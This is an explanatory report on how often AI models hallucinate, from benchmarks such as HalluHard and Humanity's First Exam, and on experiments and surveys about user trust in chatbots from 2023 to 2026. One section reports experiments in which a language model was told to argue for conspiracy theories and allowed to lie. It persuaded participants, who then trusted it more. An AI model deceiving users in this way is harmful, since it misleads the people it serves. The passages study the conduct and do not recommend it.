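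A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate on the list, 8%. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka explains that the Intelligence Index scores accuracy and avoidance of hallucination separately and gives accuracy twice the weight.

Models with equal knowledge already differed in how often they invented answers in 2025. Jackson and colleagues found that Grok 4 and GPT-5 each answered 39% of the questions correctly, but the hallucination rate was 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5, so Grok 4 was wrong on 39% of all questions and GPT-5 on 49%. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, even leading models had net scores only slightly above zero.

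Accuracy has risen quickly since then. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%. The lowest hallucination rate among the models was 17%. Fable 5.2 reached 79% accuracy on a harder version of the test, after Artificial Analysis had removed questions that most models could answer.

OpenAI's rates have moved less steadily. The rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. It then rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but the questions changed in October, between the last two measurements. The change removed questions that nearly every model got right, which should affect accuracy much more than this rate, so some of the rise may be real.

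### HalluHard and its citation checks

Short factual questions are easy to grade, but people often ask for explanations and then follow up. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote 950 opening questions for *HalluHard*, with 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another model played the user and asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. Every message included an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

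For everything except programming, a checking program picked out claims that cited a source. It searched the web, opened the cited pages or PDFs, and checked whether the source existed as described and whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. One model, for example, cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper stresses that the answers should not change over time.

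To limit costs, the team checked five claims per answer in 100 conversations on each of these three subjects. In programming, they judged whole answers and failed any that contained at least one invented software package, import or function. The published average weights all four subjects equally, so it combines a share of claims with a share of answers.

| | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search |
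|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Web search halved Claude's average rate of invented answers and reduced GPT's by less than a third. But with search, GPT did slightly worse on law and Claude did slightly worse on programming.

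Search was most effective at reducing references to sources that did not exist or were wrongly described. On research questions, the share of claims with such a reference fell with search from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT. But the cited source still did not support 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT's. Fan and colleagues note that the models could not open PDFs from the search results, and that GPT cited research papers more often while Claude cited more encyclopaedic pages. Claude may therefore have done better partly because it cited sources it could read.

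The figures without search count a true claim as a failure if its citation is wrong, so they do not show that most of what these models wrote was false. The models had to produce their citations from memory, which also led models to fabricate in Naboulsi's experiments. The questions were also deliberately hard, and half of the questions about research came from papers that had been cited only 5 to 30 times.

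The checking program also makes mistakes. Two postgraduates labelled more than 120 claims by hand, and the program agreed with them 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. The postgraduates agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Differences of two or three points between models are therefore weak evidence, but the fall from 60.0% to 30.2% is much too large for the program's mistakes to explain.

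Errors became more common later in the conversations that required citations. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer appeared again in later answers, since the model's input for each reply includes its earlier answers. In programming conversations, errors became less common, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower. A user who finds a false reference in a long conversation may do better to start a new conversation than to ask for a correction.

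Fan and colleagues also asked short questions about obscure artworks and papers, some real and some made up. The models abstained more often on the made-up ones and invented answers more often about the real ones. This fits Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku would answer when it recognised a name, even if it knew too little about the person. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the models in the table, so its percentages describe the start of 2026.

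Models can also make unsupported statements when they have all the knowledge they need. *HalluWorld* (2026) compares what models write with small artificial worlds whose true state is known. On its hardest tasks, GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 17.1%, slightly worse than the 15.5% for o3, a much older OpenAI model. GPT-5.5 once had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, but knowing more real-world facts doesn't help with tasks set in artificial worlds.

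### Easy questions asked repeatedly

On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind released a test of questions that most people find easy, described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 18 models 544 prompts, in families of four similar questions. For one prompt, the model has to count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

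The five best models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try. A stricter standard required a model to be right across repeated runs and across all the variants in a family. By that standard, the same five models scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, and another model scored only 18.6%. That model could solve nearly every task at least once, so its errors came mostly from inconsistency.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, writes that even the best model fails nearly 8% of the time. That figure uses the stricter standard, where one error anywhere in a family counts as a failure. On any single try, the top five models were wrong only 2% to 4% of the time.

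Even 2% to 4% is probably higher than the error rate on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an opening question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries. They also looked for failures that would seem absurd to people, starting from examples that had spread on social media. Google ran the test and made two of those five models, but no Google model came first (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

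Most of these mistakes have little to do with text from the web. Visual tasks accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. Miscounting mugs is a hallucination in the broad sense, because the picture doesn't support the answer, but removing false web pages from the training data would not prevent it.

### One wrong answer in a hundred

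Suppose an assistant gives a wrong answer to one question in a hundred, and a user asks it 20 questions a day. The chance that all 20 answers are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so she gets at least one wrong answer on about 18% of days. The chance of a week without an error, over 140 questions, is about 24%. Over a year, she gets about 73 wrong answers to 7,300 questions.

The daily and weekly figures are calculated as if errors were spread evenly, but real errors are not. If most errors involve pictures, a user who only asks about grammar may go months without seeing one, while someone who counts stock from photographs may see several a week.

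Illingworth takes two minutes to look up a number in its original source. If she checked every answer this way, she would spend 40 minutes a day and find a mistake about once every five days, or one for every 200 minutes of checking. If the assistant improved to one wrong answer in a thousand, finding each error would take about 33 hours.

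## Experiments on trust after a wrong or offensive answer, 2023–2026

Few people will spend much time checking an assistant's answers, so the harm its errors do depends largely on how users react to them. A wrong answer can lower a user's trust only if the user learns it was wrong. There are therefore three separate questions: whether users notice errors, whether they trust the assistant less once they know, and whether that trust comes back.

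Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey reviewed the research and found that researchers often confuse three responses to an answer, according to Analysis Group (2026), the consultancy where O'Laughlin works. These are scepticism (recognising that the answer is wrong or needs checking), verification (looking it up) and reliance (using it in a decision).

### A betting game from 2023

An early experiment at ETH Zurich measured trust by having participants bet money on whether an AI system was right. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed each participant 60 questions, one at a time, with the system's answer and its stated confidence. Participants judged whether each answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their judgment. They then saw whether the answer was right and how much they had won or lost.

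The AI was simulated by a program that decided at random whether each answer was right and how confident the system would appear. The questions had fictional premises because participants in a trial with real trivia had looked up the answers to earn more. In its normal mode, the system was right 70% of the time. It showed a confidence of 45% to 85% when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong, so participants could learn that higher confidence meant an answer was more likely to be right.

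Some participants saw only normal answers. Others saw ten normal answers, then five wrong ones with a stated confidence of 70% to 100%, then 45 more normal ones. After the five errors, the second group bet an average of about 5 cents per question, compared with 7 cents in the first group. The second group also judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 89% in the first, although the system now behaved the same way for everyone.

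The researchers also tested the opposite fault by showing participants five right answers with a stated confidence of only 10% to 40%. This lowered bets less than the confident errors did, but participants later earned almost as little, 4.2 cents per question compared with 4.0 cents after confident errors. People who had seen neither fault earned 5.2 cents.

In a further test, the number of confident errors varied from none to nine.

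| Confident errors | Average bet soon after | Average bet after question 40 | Judged correctly soon after | Judged correctly after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

The drop in bets after a single error could have been due to chance. Bets fell further with three and five errors, then levelled off. Bets hardly recovered by the end of the session, but participants' judgement often did. After nine errors, the share of answers they judged correctly rose from 72% to 84%. They had largely relearned how to read the confidence number, but still bet less on it than people who had seen no errors.

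The bets measure trust in the answers imperfectly. Participants who were sure that an answer was wrong could bet 10 cents on that, so a low bet shows that they were unsure when to believe the system, not that they thought it was usually wrong. The sessions averaged less than seven minutes, too short to show whether trust in an assistant returns over weeks of use.

People can also lose trust in an AI whose stated confidence is too low. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) compared participants who had help judging whether an AI's stated confidence matched its accuracy with participants who did not. With help, most people could tell when the AI was overconfident or underconfident. Their average trust in an overconfident AI's predictions was 4.4, lower than among people without help, as one would hope. But the help also lowered trust in an underconfident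 AI's predictions, from 5.0 to 4.4, even though that AI was more accurate than its stated confidence suggested. Participants seem to have treated any mismatch as a fault in the whole system.

### Errors that users miss

Participants in the betting game learned of every error immediately, but real users often aren't told when an answer is wrong. They have to judge it by how it reads, even though a false answer can be better written than a true one.

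Communication scientists at Radboud University studied how fluent language affects a chatbot's credibility. According to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

Readers may have noticed the errors and still rated the two chatbots equally. Suppose they took off one point for false statements and one point for a curt style. The eloquent, wrong chatbot and the curt, correct one would then get the same rating. The result does show that style can make up for falsehood in an overall judgement, which matters to anyone choosing between assistants by general impression.

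UC Irvine (2025) describes research in which people had more confidence in longer explanations, even when the answers were no more accurate. Changing the wording to match the model's own confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. This works only if the model's confidence is at least somewhat predictive of whether its answers are right.

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and got an answer containing false information, written in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

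Participants trusted the highly conversational assistant more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to what they call the negative machine heuristic, the common assumption that machines work mechanically and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. A highly conversational answer made participants less likely to assume this of the assistant, and so less wary of it.

The experiment also tested remedies. As McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes, participants saw one of the following:

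- no verification tool
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- an optional button that checked whether evidence supported the answer
- the same kind of button, which they had to press before continuing

The icon alone did not help. Trust fell only among participants who pressed a button, and nearly half of those given the choice did so. Comparing people who chose to press it with people who didn't provides weak evidence about the tool, because sceptical people may be more likely to press it. The compulsory button avoids this problem because the researchers assigned it at random.

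All the assistant's answers were false, so lower trust was always the right reaction. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a verification button helps people tell true answers from false ones or just makes them warier of every answer. A tool that caused users to reject true medical advice could also do harm.

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people true answers as well as answers with minor or major hallucinations, with or without a warning about possible inaccuracies. Participants rated the true answers as most accurate and the major hallucinations as least accurate. The warning made them better at detecting hallucinations without noticeably lowering their belief in the true answers, a better result than Liao and Sundar got with their icon.

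In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that people continued to rely on a chatbot even when they had fact-checking tools. Some participants always checked its answers and others never did, depending on characteristics of the user. A warm manner in the chatbot made people more likely to agree with its wrong answers. Participants who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, but this may be partly because careful people both consult more sources and make fewer mistakes.

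Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, had people take a difficult quiz with a chatbot and found that they were less susceptible to its false answers when it was polite. Politeness differs from warmth and chattiness, and a polite chatbot may leave users more room to disagree, although this explanation is a guess.

Users who do not know that an assistant has misled them may trust it more. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It persuaded participants in both directions. Those who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative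 and collaborative, and reported greater trust in AI, than those who heard the case against it.

Later corrections reversed the effect on belief. The model's arguments for a conspiracy also had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards. An instruction to give only accurate information made the model much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. The experiments show what a model can do when someone deliberately sets it up to deceive. They don't measure the effect of ordinary hallucinations, but they show that false answers can lead directly to high trust.

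### Ratings before and after people learned the truth

For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults, all of whom used AI at least monthly, a screenshot of one question to a chatbot and its answer in June 2025. After viewing it for at least 30 seconds, participants rated the accuracy of the answer, their trust in the chatbot's answers and their overall impression, each from 1 to 5. On the next screen they learned whether the answer was right, and they then rated their trust and impression again.

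Each participant saw one of three questions, about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration in physics, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The researchers chose these topics because people had attached low, medium and high importance to accuracy in them. Some participants saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The wrong answers were to water the snake plant every day, to multiply force by mass instead of dividing, and to start the drug at a dose five times too high.

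Some participants saw only the answer. The rest also saw one of five indicators:

- a label giving the chatbot's confidence as high or low
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, such as advice to double-check with a favourite gardening resource

Participants rated wrong answers almost as accurate as correct ones, with averages of 3.63 and 3.78. The confidence indicators, which the researchers had assigned at random, affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct. Among participants who saw an indicator, answers marked as high-confidence were rated 3.77 for accuracy and answers marked as low-confidence 3.62.

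Warren and colleagues report many differences as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. The last column below converts d into the chance that a random person from the first group gives a higher rating than a random person from the second, where 50% means no difference. The conversion assumes that ratings follow a bell curve, so it is approximate.

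| Comparison | Cohen's d | Chance that the first rating is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of correct and wrong answers, before the reveal | 0.16 | 55% |
| Trust after correct and wrong answers, before the reveal | 0.08 | 52% |
| Trust with a confidence label and with a percentage, before the reveal | 0.13 | 54% |
| Trust on gardening and on medicine, before the reveal | 0.25 | 57% |
| Trust after correct and wrong answers, after the reveal | 1.94 | 91% |

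Before the reveal, the topic affected trust about three times as much as whether the answer was right. Participants trusted the medical answers least, whichever indicator they saw. The wording may partly explain this, since the medical answers advised readers to consult a healthcare professional. The experiment used only one question per topic, so it cannot separate the effect of medicine in general from the effect of the specific medical question.

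Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of confidence indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust, and correctness mattered far more than any other factor. Among participants who had seen an indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 points after a wrong one. The scale may explain part of this difference, because someone who starts at 4 can rise by only one point but fall by three.

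Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable, because trust dropped more when a high-confidence answer proved wrong than when a low-confidence answer proved right. But that comparison mixes the effect of the indicator with the much larger effect of the answer being wrong. Across right and wrong answers together, trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence indicator and by 0.41 after a low-confidence one, a small difference in favor of cautious indicators.

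### Why confidence labels and sources did so little

The same team had interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 in March 2025, who disagreed about what a chatbot's confidence meant. Some took 85% confidence as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as a measure of how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so she did not need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

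A user who reads 85% as the chance that the answer is right should expect an error about one time in seven and check anything important. But if she thinks it means that the chatbot has already checked the answer, she has no reason to check it herself, and even a perfectly calibrated number would mislead her.

Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact, but percentages produced the lowest initial trust in the experiment. This does not make them a worse indicator, since a figure such as 85% makes it explicit that some answers will be wrong, unlike a label such as "high confidence". A useful indicator raises trust in right answers and lowers it in wrong ones, and an average trust rating does not measure whether it does both.

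Sources have a different advantage, because users can open them and check the answer themselves. Participants who saw source icons with a sentence about confidence gave the highest ratings when asked whether they had enough information to evaluate the answer, averaging 3.50 compared with 3.34 for the confidence bubble. But they saw only a screenshot and could not open the sources, so the experiment tested only the effect of seeing that sources exist.

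Interviewees said they might not open a link when in a hurry, and some had followed links to websites that did not exist. They preferred designs that showed the relevant excerpt next to the claim. This would save effort and make it easier to notice when a real source does not support the claim, which was the fault Fan and colleagues found most often on research questions.

Earlier experiments that Warren and colleagues cite suggest what such tools can achieve. In one, people who checked the sources became better at deciding when to rely on the AI but still accepted some wrong answers. In another, highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people reject more of the correct answers. Any remedy therefore has to be judged both on how often people accept wrong answers and on how often they reject correct ones.

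### Distrust limited to particular uses

In everyday use, people learn about an assistant's errors over months and apply what they learn to some tasks more than others. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people in Germany, Switzerland and Austria about this online from December 2024 to January 2025, using mostly open questions. Of the 187 participants who used language models, 68% reported having experienced a hallucination.

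In the survey, 49% of users said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen a lot. Some participants had been sceptical from the start, so unchanged trust does not necessarily mean that a user ignores errors. Others had not known about hallucinations until the survey showed them an example. One of them, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, wondered whether to stop using it altogether.

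Many participants said their trust depended on the task. One trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake would not matter, but only 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. Another relied on it heavily for everyday questions and purchases but would never trust it on important, complex questions outside their own knowledge. One participant went back to web searches, and another kept ChatGPT only as a supporting tool. Trust that varies by task is closer to the calibrated trust that Ryser and colleagues recommend than blind acceptance or a general loss of trust would be.

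People's reports of their own checking are less reliable. In this survey, 38% said they always verified answers, 51% said it depended on the situation and 11% said they never did. When Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users in May 2025, 14 said they always verified answers and 39 said they never did. The questions and samples differed, but a gap this large suggests that people mean different things by "always". Some of Ryser and colleagues' participants said they verified everything, then admitted accepting ChatGPT's summaries unchecked.

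Users also differ in how they choose which answers to check. In the American survey, 39% said they double-check when the subject is important. Several participants in the European survey instead checked answers that seemed strange or unclear. Ryser and colleagues recommend intuition as one aid, especially when no better check is possible, but warn that it can mislead.

In Warren and colleagues' experiment, wrong answers looked almost as accurate as right ones, which counts against relying on intuition alone. Users can usually judge how serious a mistake would be more easily than whether an answer is wrong. Someone about to take a medicine, for example, knows that the dose matters, even if the wrong dose looks plausible.

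### Three ways to use 100 answers

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. A mistake would have serious consequences on 30 of the questions. Errors are as common on those 30 as on the rest, so six of the 20 wrong answers are serious. Checking an answer takes two minutes and always shows whether it is correct.

One user accepts every answer. Another accepts the first four, learns that the fifth, a minor one, is wrong, and rejects all later answers. A third checks only the 30 answers with serious consequences.

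| | Right answers used | Wrong answers used | Serious errors accepted | Time spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 6 | None |
| Rejects everything after one error | 4 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Checks the 30 serious answers | 80 | 14 | 0 | 1 hour |

The user who gives up after one error avoids the other 19 errors but also loses 76 right answers. If she needs five minutes to answer each of the remaining 95 questions elsewhere, she will spend almost eight hours on them. The selective checker spends one hour and accepts 14 minor errors. She could remove those too by checking everything, which would take another two hours and 20 minutes.

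Her advantage depends on which answers she checks. If she instead checks the 30 that look most doubtful, and wrong answers look no different from correct ones, she will still find about six errors. On average, fewer than two of those will be serious, so she will accept at least four serious errors. If wrong answers look slightly more doubtful than correct ones, as in Warren and colleagues' experiment, she will do only slightly better.

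It can still be best to stop using the assistant for one kind of task. If the user asked only eight questions about drug doses, and all six serious errors were in the answers to those questions, the user would be better off no longer asking the assistant about doses but still using it for everything else.

A survey might not distinguish the user who accepts every answer from the one who checks the serious ones. Both continue to use the assistant for all 100 questions, and both may describe it as fairly trustworthy. Their results differ because only the second user checks serious answers before acting on them. Experiments that record only ratings of trust, as Warren and colleagues' did, therefore cannot show how many errors people would have acted on.

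### Competence and character

Trusting an assistant involves more than trusting its facts. Research on trust between people distinguishes trust in someone's ability from trust in their character, which includes integrity and benevolence. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers have adapted these ideas to machines by asking how well a system performs, whether its workings are understandable and confidential, and what its developer or operator intends. Trust in a chatbot's character may therefore be largely trust in the company or institution that provides it.

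Hannig and colleagues surveyed 526 students and employees at a German university that offered its own chatbot. The university had taken an outside provider's language model and changed mainly the interface, adding its logo and colours. The 116 people who regularly used both this chatbot and ChatGPT trusted the university's more, felt that it protected their privacy better and reported fewer hallucinations from it.

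Users may have transferred their trust in the university to its chatbot. There are other possible explanations, since the two systems had different settings and people may have used them for different tasks. The university also showed its warning about false information only on the login page, while ChatGPT showed one below the text box, and people who saw fewer warnings may have checked less for errors.

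The wording of an answer can affect the two kinds of trust differently. In an experiment with 24 people at Aalborg University, confident answers increased trust, especially in the chatbot's competence. But some participants became suspicious when the chatbot sounded too confident and couldn't support its claims, and some found it more honest when it admitted uncertainty. The sample is too small to show how common these reactions are.

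In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) asked 193 people to rate qualities related to both competence and character. In supervised sessions designed to provoke hallucinations, participants wrote their own prompts and rated the answers on scales from −1 to 1. The average was 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for whether they could verify the sources, and 0.09 for whether the presentation was free of deception. Users were more critical of how the models presented their claims than of the claims themselves. Nobody checked which answers were right, so the ratings reflect users' impressions.

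Ratings of the five qualities on the scale tended to rise and fall together, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.72. People who thought an answer was inaccurate were also more likely to find it deceptive. A factual error may therefore also damage trust in the assistant's character, particularly if the assistant stated it confidently or cited a source that did not support it.

None of these experiments exposed users to offensive or bigoted output, so they do not show how trust changes after abuse such as Grok's antisemitic posts. Their results on factual errors should not be applied to such abuse, because participants had to be told that the advice about the snake plant was wrong, while people usually recognise an insult themselves. Bias can be harder to notice. If an assistant describes applicants from one ethnic group slightly less favourably, a user who sees only one description has nothing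 to compare it with.

After an assistant produces offensive output, users might rely on its facts as much as before, or might conclude that a company that failed to prevent the abuse has probably been careless about facts too. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to an assistant that is accurate and polite, inaccurate and polite, or accurate and sometimes insulting. They could then count how many right and wrong answers each group accepted, and ask separately about competence and character.

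Such an experiment would also need to vary where the offensive words came from. Users may blame a company less for abuse that someone requested than for abuse that its assistant produced unprompted, and they may react differently when the assistant quotes a web page. To protect participants, researchers would probably have to use fairly mild insults, so the results might underestimate the effect of the worst output.

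## Surveys of public trust and use, 2023–2026

Experiments measure how people react in the minutes after a wrong answer. Researchers have to ask similar people the same question year after year to learn whether the public trusts AI more or less as its use spreads. Few surveys have done this, and some widely reported changes in trust come partly from changes in the question or in who answered it.

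### American adults

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 5,119 adults by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center. Pew recruits its panel by writing to random addresses, which makes the results a better guide to the whole country than an open online poll. In August 2024, 33% of adults said they had ever used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. In February 2026, 49% said they used one. The newer question leaves out people who tried a chatbot once and gave it up, so the real rise was probably a little larger than 16 percentage points.

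Both surveys also asked how much confidence people had in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Each time, 8% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence, and 59% had not too much or none. This confidence stayed the same while use rose by about half, but the question was about companies' conduct rather than the accuracy of chatbots' answers. On a question more closely related to accuracy, 58% of chatbot users said in 2026 that chatbots made them better informed, and 10% said chatbots made them less informed.

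The age groups that use chatbots most are also the most pessimistic about AI.

| Age | Use chatbots | Expect AI to affect society negatively |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 48% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 39% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 38% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 35% |

A student can expect AI to take the job she is training for and still find that it explains statistics well, so a poll about AI's effect on society does not measure trust in its answers.

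### Software developers

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, surveys developers around the world every year. Its figures are the usual evidence that trust falls as use rises. The *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) asked respondents how much they trusted the accuracy of AI tools' output in their work, on a five-point scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". The table combines its results with those for 2025 and 2026.

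| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | – |
| Have a favourable view of them | 77% | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Trust their accuracy | – | 43% | 33% | New question |
| Distrust their accuracy | – | 31% | 46% | New question |

Stack Overflow announced its 2025 results under the headline *Stack Overflow's 2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). However, part of the fall in trust probably came from a change in who answered. In 2024, Stack Overflow seems to have put the trust question only to people who used AI tools, since 37,302 people answered it and about 37,600 (61.8% of 60,907) said they used the tools.

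In 2025, Stack Overflow seems to have asked non-users of AI as well as users whether they trusted it. Its *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users trusted AI in that year's survey, compared with 30% of weekly users. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) puts these groups at 47.1% and 17.7% of respondents, or about 60% and 22% of AI users. If only users had answered, at least 36% would have trusted AI (0.60 × 49 + 0.22 × 30), even if no occasional users did. The published figure is 33%, so non-users must have lowered it, assuming all these figures come from the same question.

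Occasional users probably trusted AI no more than weekly users did. If so, trust among all users fell from 43% in 2024 to between 36% and 41% in 2025, a drop of two to seven percentage points rather than ten.

The drop in favourable views may have a similar cause. In 2024, the number of people who answered that question was about the same as the number who used AI or planned to. In 2025, 84% of respondents used AI or planned to. If all respondents answered the question that year, up to 71% of those who used AI or planned to (60 out of 84) could have had a favourable view, almost the same share as in 2024.

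Among people learning to code, trust fell from 49.1% to 37.4% while use rose from 63.0% to 73.3%. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) offers another explanation for the fall in trust, suggesting that a neutral answer added in 2025 drew some people away from the other answers. But the 2024 survey already had a neutral answer, and 23.4% of learners chose it.

The usage figures also need some care. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents choose to take part, and that the 2025 survey replaced a yes-or-no question with one about frequency. Someone who opens ChatGPT once a month might have answered "no" to the old question but counted as a user under the new one.

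Trust also differs by country. In 2025, 56% of developers in India trusted AI tools, compared with 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany. If Germans replaced Indians in a tenth of the sample, overall trust would fall by more than three points without anyone changing their mind. Responses fell from about 65,000 in 2024 to 49,000 in 2025 and 30,903 in 2026, so the mix of respondents could easily have changed.

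Stack Overflow wrote a new question about trust in AI for its 2026 survey. *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The new answers show that this increase is not a real trend.

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
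| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% includes everyone who chose one of the four answers that begin with "trust". A developer who trusts AI only for low-risk tasks could reasonably have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025. The new question is still better, because it covers when people trust AI as well as whether they do. Most developers have the kind of limited trust that researchers recommend, and only about one in 15 trusts AI with important decisions.

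### Forty-seven countries and the news

The most widely quoted international study is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a project of the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. It surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Melbourne Business School calls it the most comprehensive study of its kind (*Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). Of those surveyed, 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it (Bailiwick Express, *An untameable beast*).

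Of the respondents, 54% were unwilling to trust AI but only 34% were not regular users, so at least 20% used AI regularly without being willing to trust it. HRD's *Australia lags in trust despite AI growing use* reports that 50% of respondents in Australia used AI regularly and 36% were willing to trust it, so at least 14% were regular users who were unwilling to trust it.

Gillespie and Lockey's team also found people less trusting of AI and more worried about it than in a study from before ChatGPT's release. The team asked about AI systems in general, though, and what people picture when they hear that term has surely changed since then. Someone who thought of a navigation app in 2022 and a chatbot in 2025 could have reported lower trust the second time without trusting either one less.

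The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, surveys people about news. Its *Digital News Report 2026* covers almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), also from the institute, reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, though only 1% of people call AI their main source. Trust in news from chatbots is 20% overall, 44% among users and 17% among non-users.

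About nine tenths of the sample don't get news this way, so the 20% mostly reflects their opinion and is a poor measure of how satisfied users are.

Users may trust chatbots more because experience has reassured them, or because people who already trusted chatbots chose to use them. Disappointed people may also stop using chatbots, which would raise the share of users who trust them even if nobody's trust increased. For example, if 44 of 100 users trust a chatbot and ten of the others stop using it, the share rises from 44% to 49% (44 of 90). Only repeated surveys of the same people could separate these explanations. The same uncertainty applies to the higher trust among developers who use AI daily.

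### Why people use what they don't trust

Convenience explains much of the use of these tools. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 39% of people who used chatbots for news said they were faster than other news sources, and 42% wanted more depth or explanation. In 2024, 81% of the developers who answered Stack Overflow's question about the benefits of AI hoped it would make them more productive.

A tool can save time even if it is often wrong. Suppose a developer needs 30 minutes to write a piece of code. An assistant drafts it in one minute, and she tests the draft in five. If two out of three drafts work, and she writes the code herself when one doesn't, she spends 16 minutes on average (6 + 30 ÷ 3). She could truthfully say in a survey that she distrusts the assistant and still be right to use it every day.

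Her advantage depends on noticing failures quickly. If she spends 45 minutes trying to repair each failed draft before giving up, her average rises to 31 minutes, and she would do better without the assistant. This is a common problem. In 2025, 45% of developers complained that debugging AI-generated code takes a lot of time, and ADTmag reported that their main frustration was output that is almost right.

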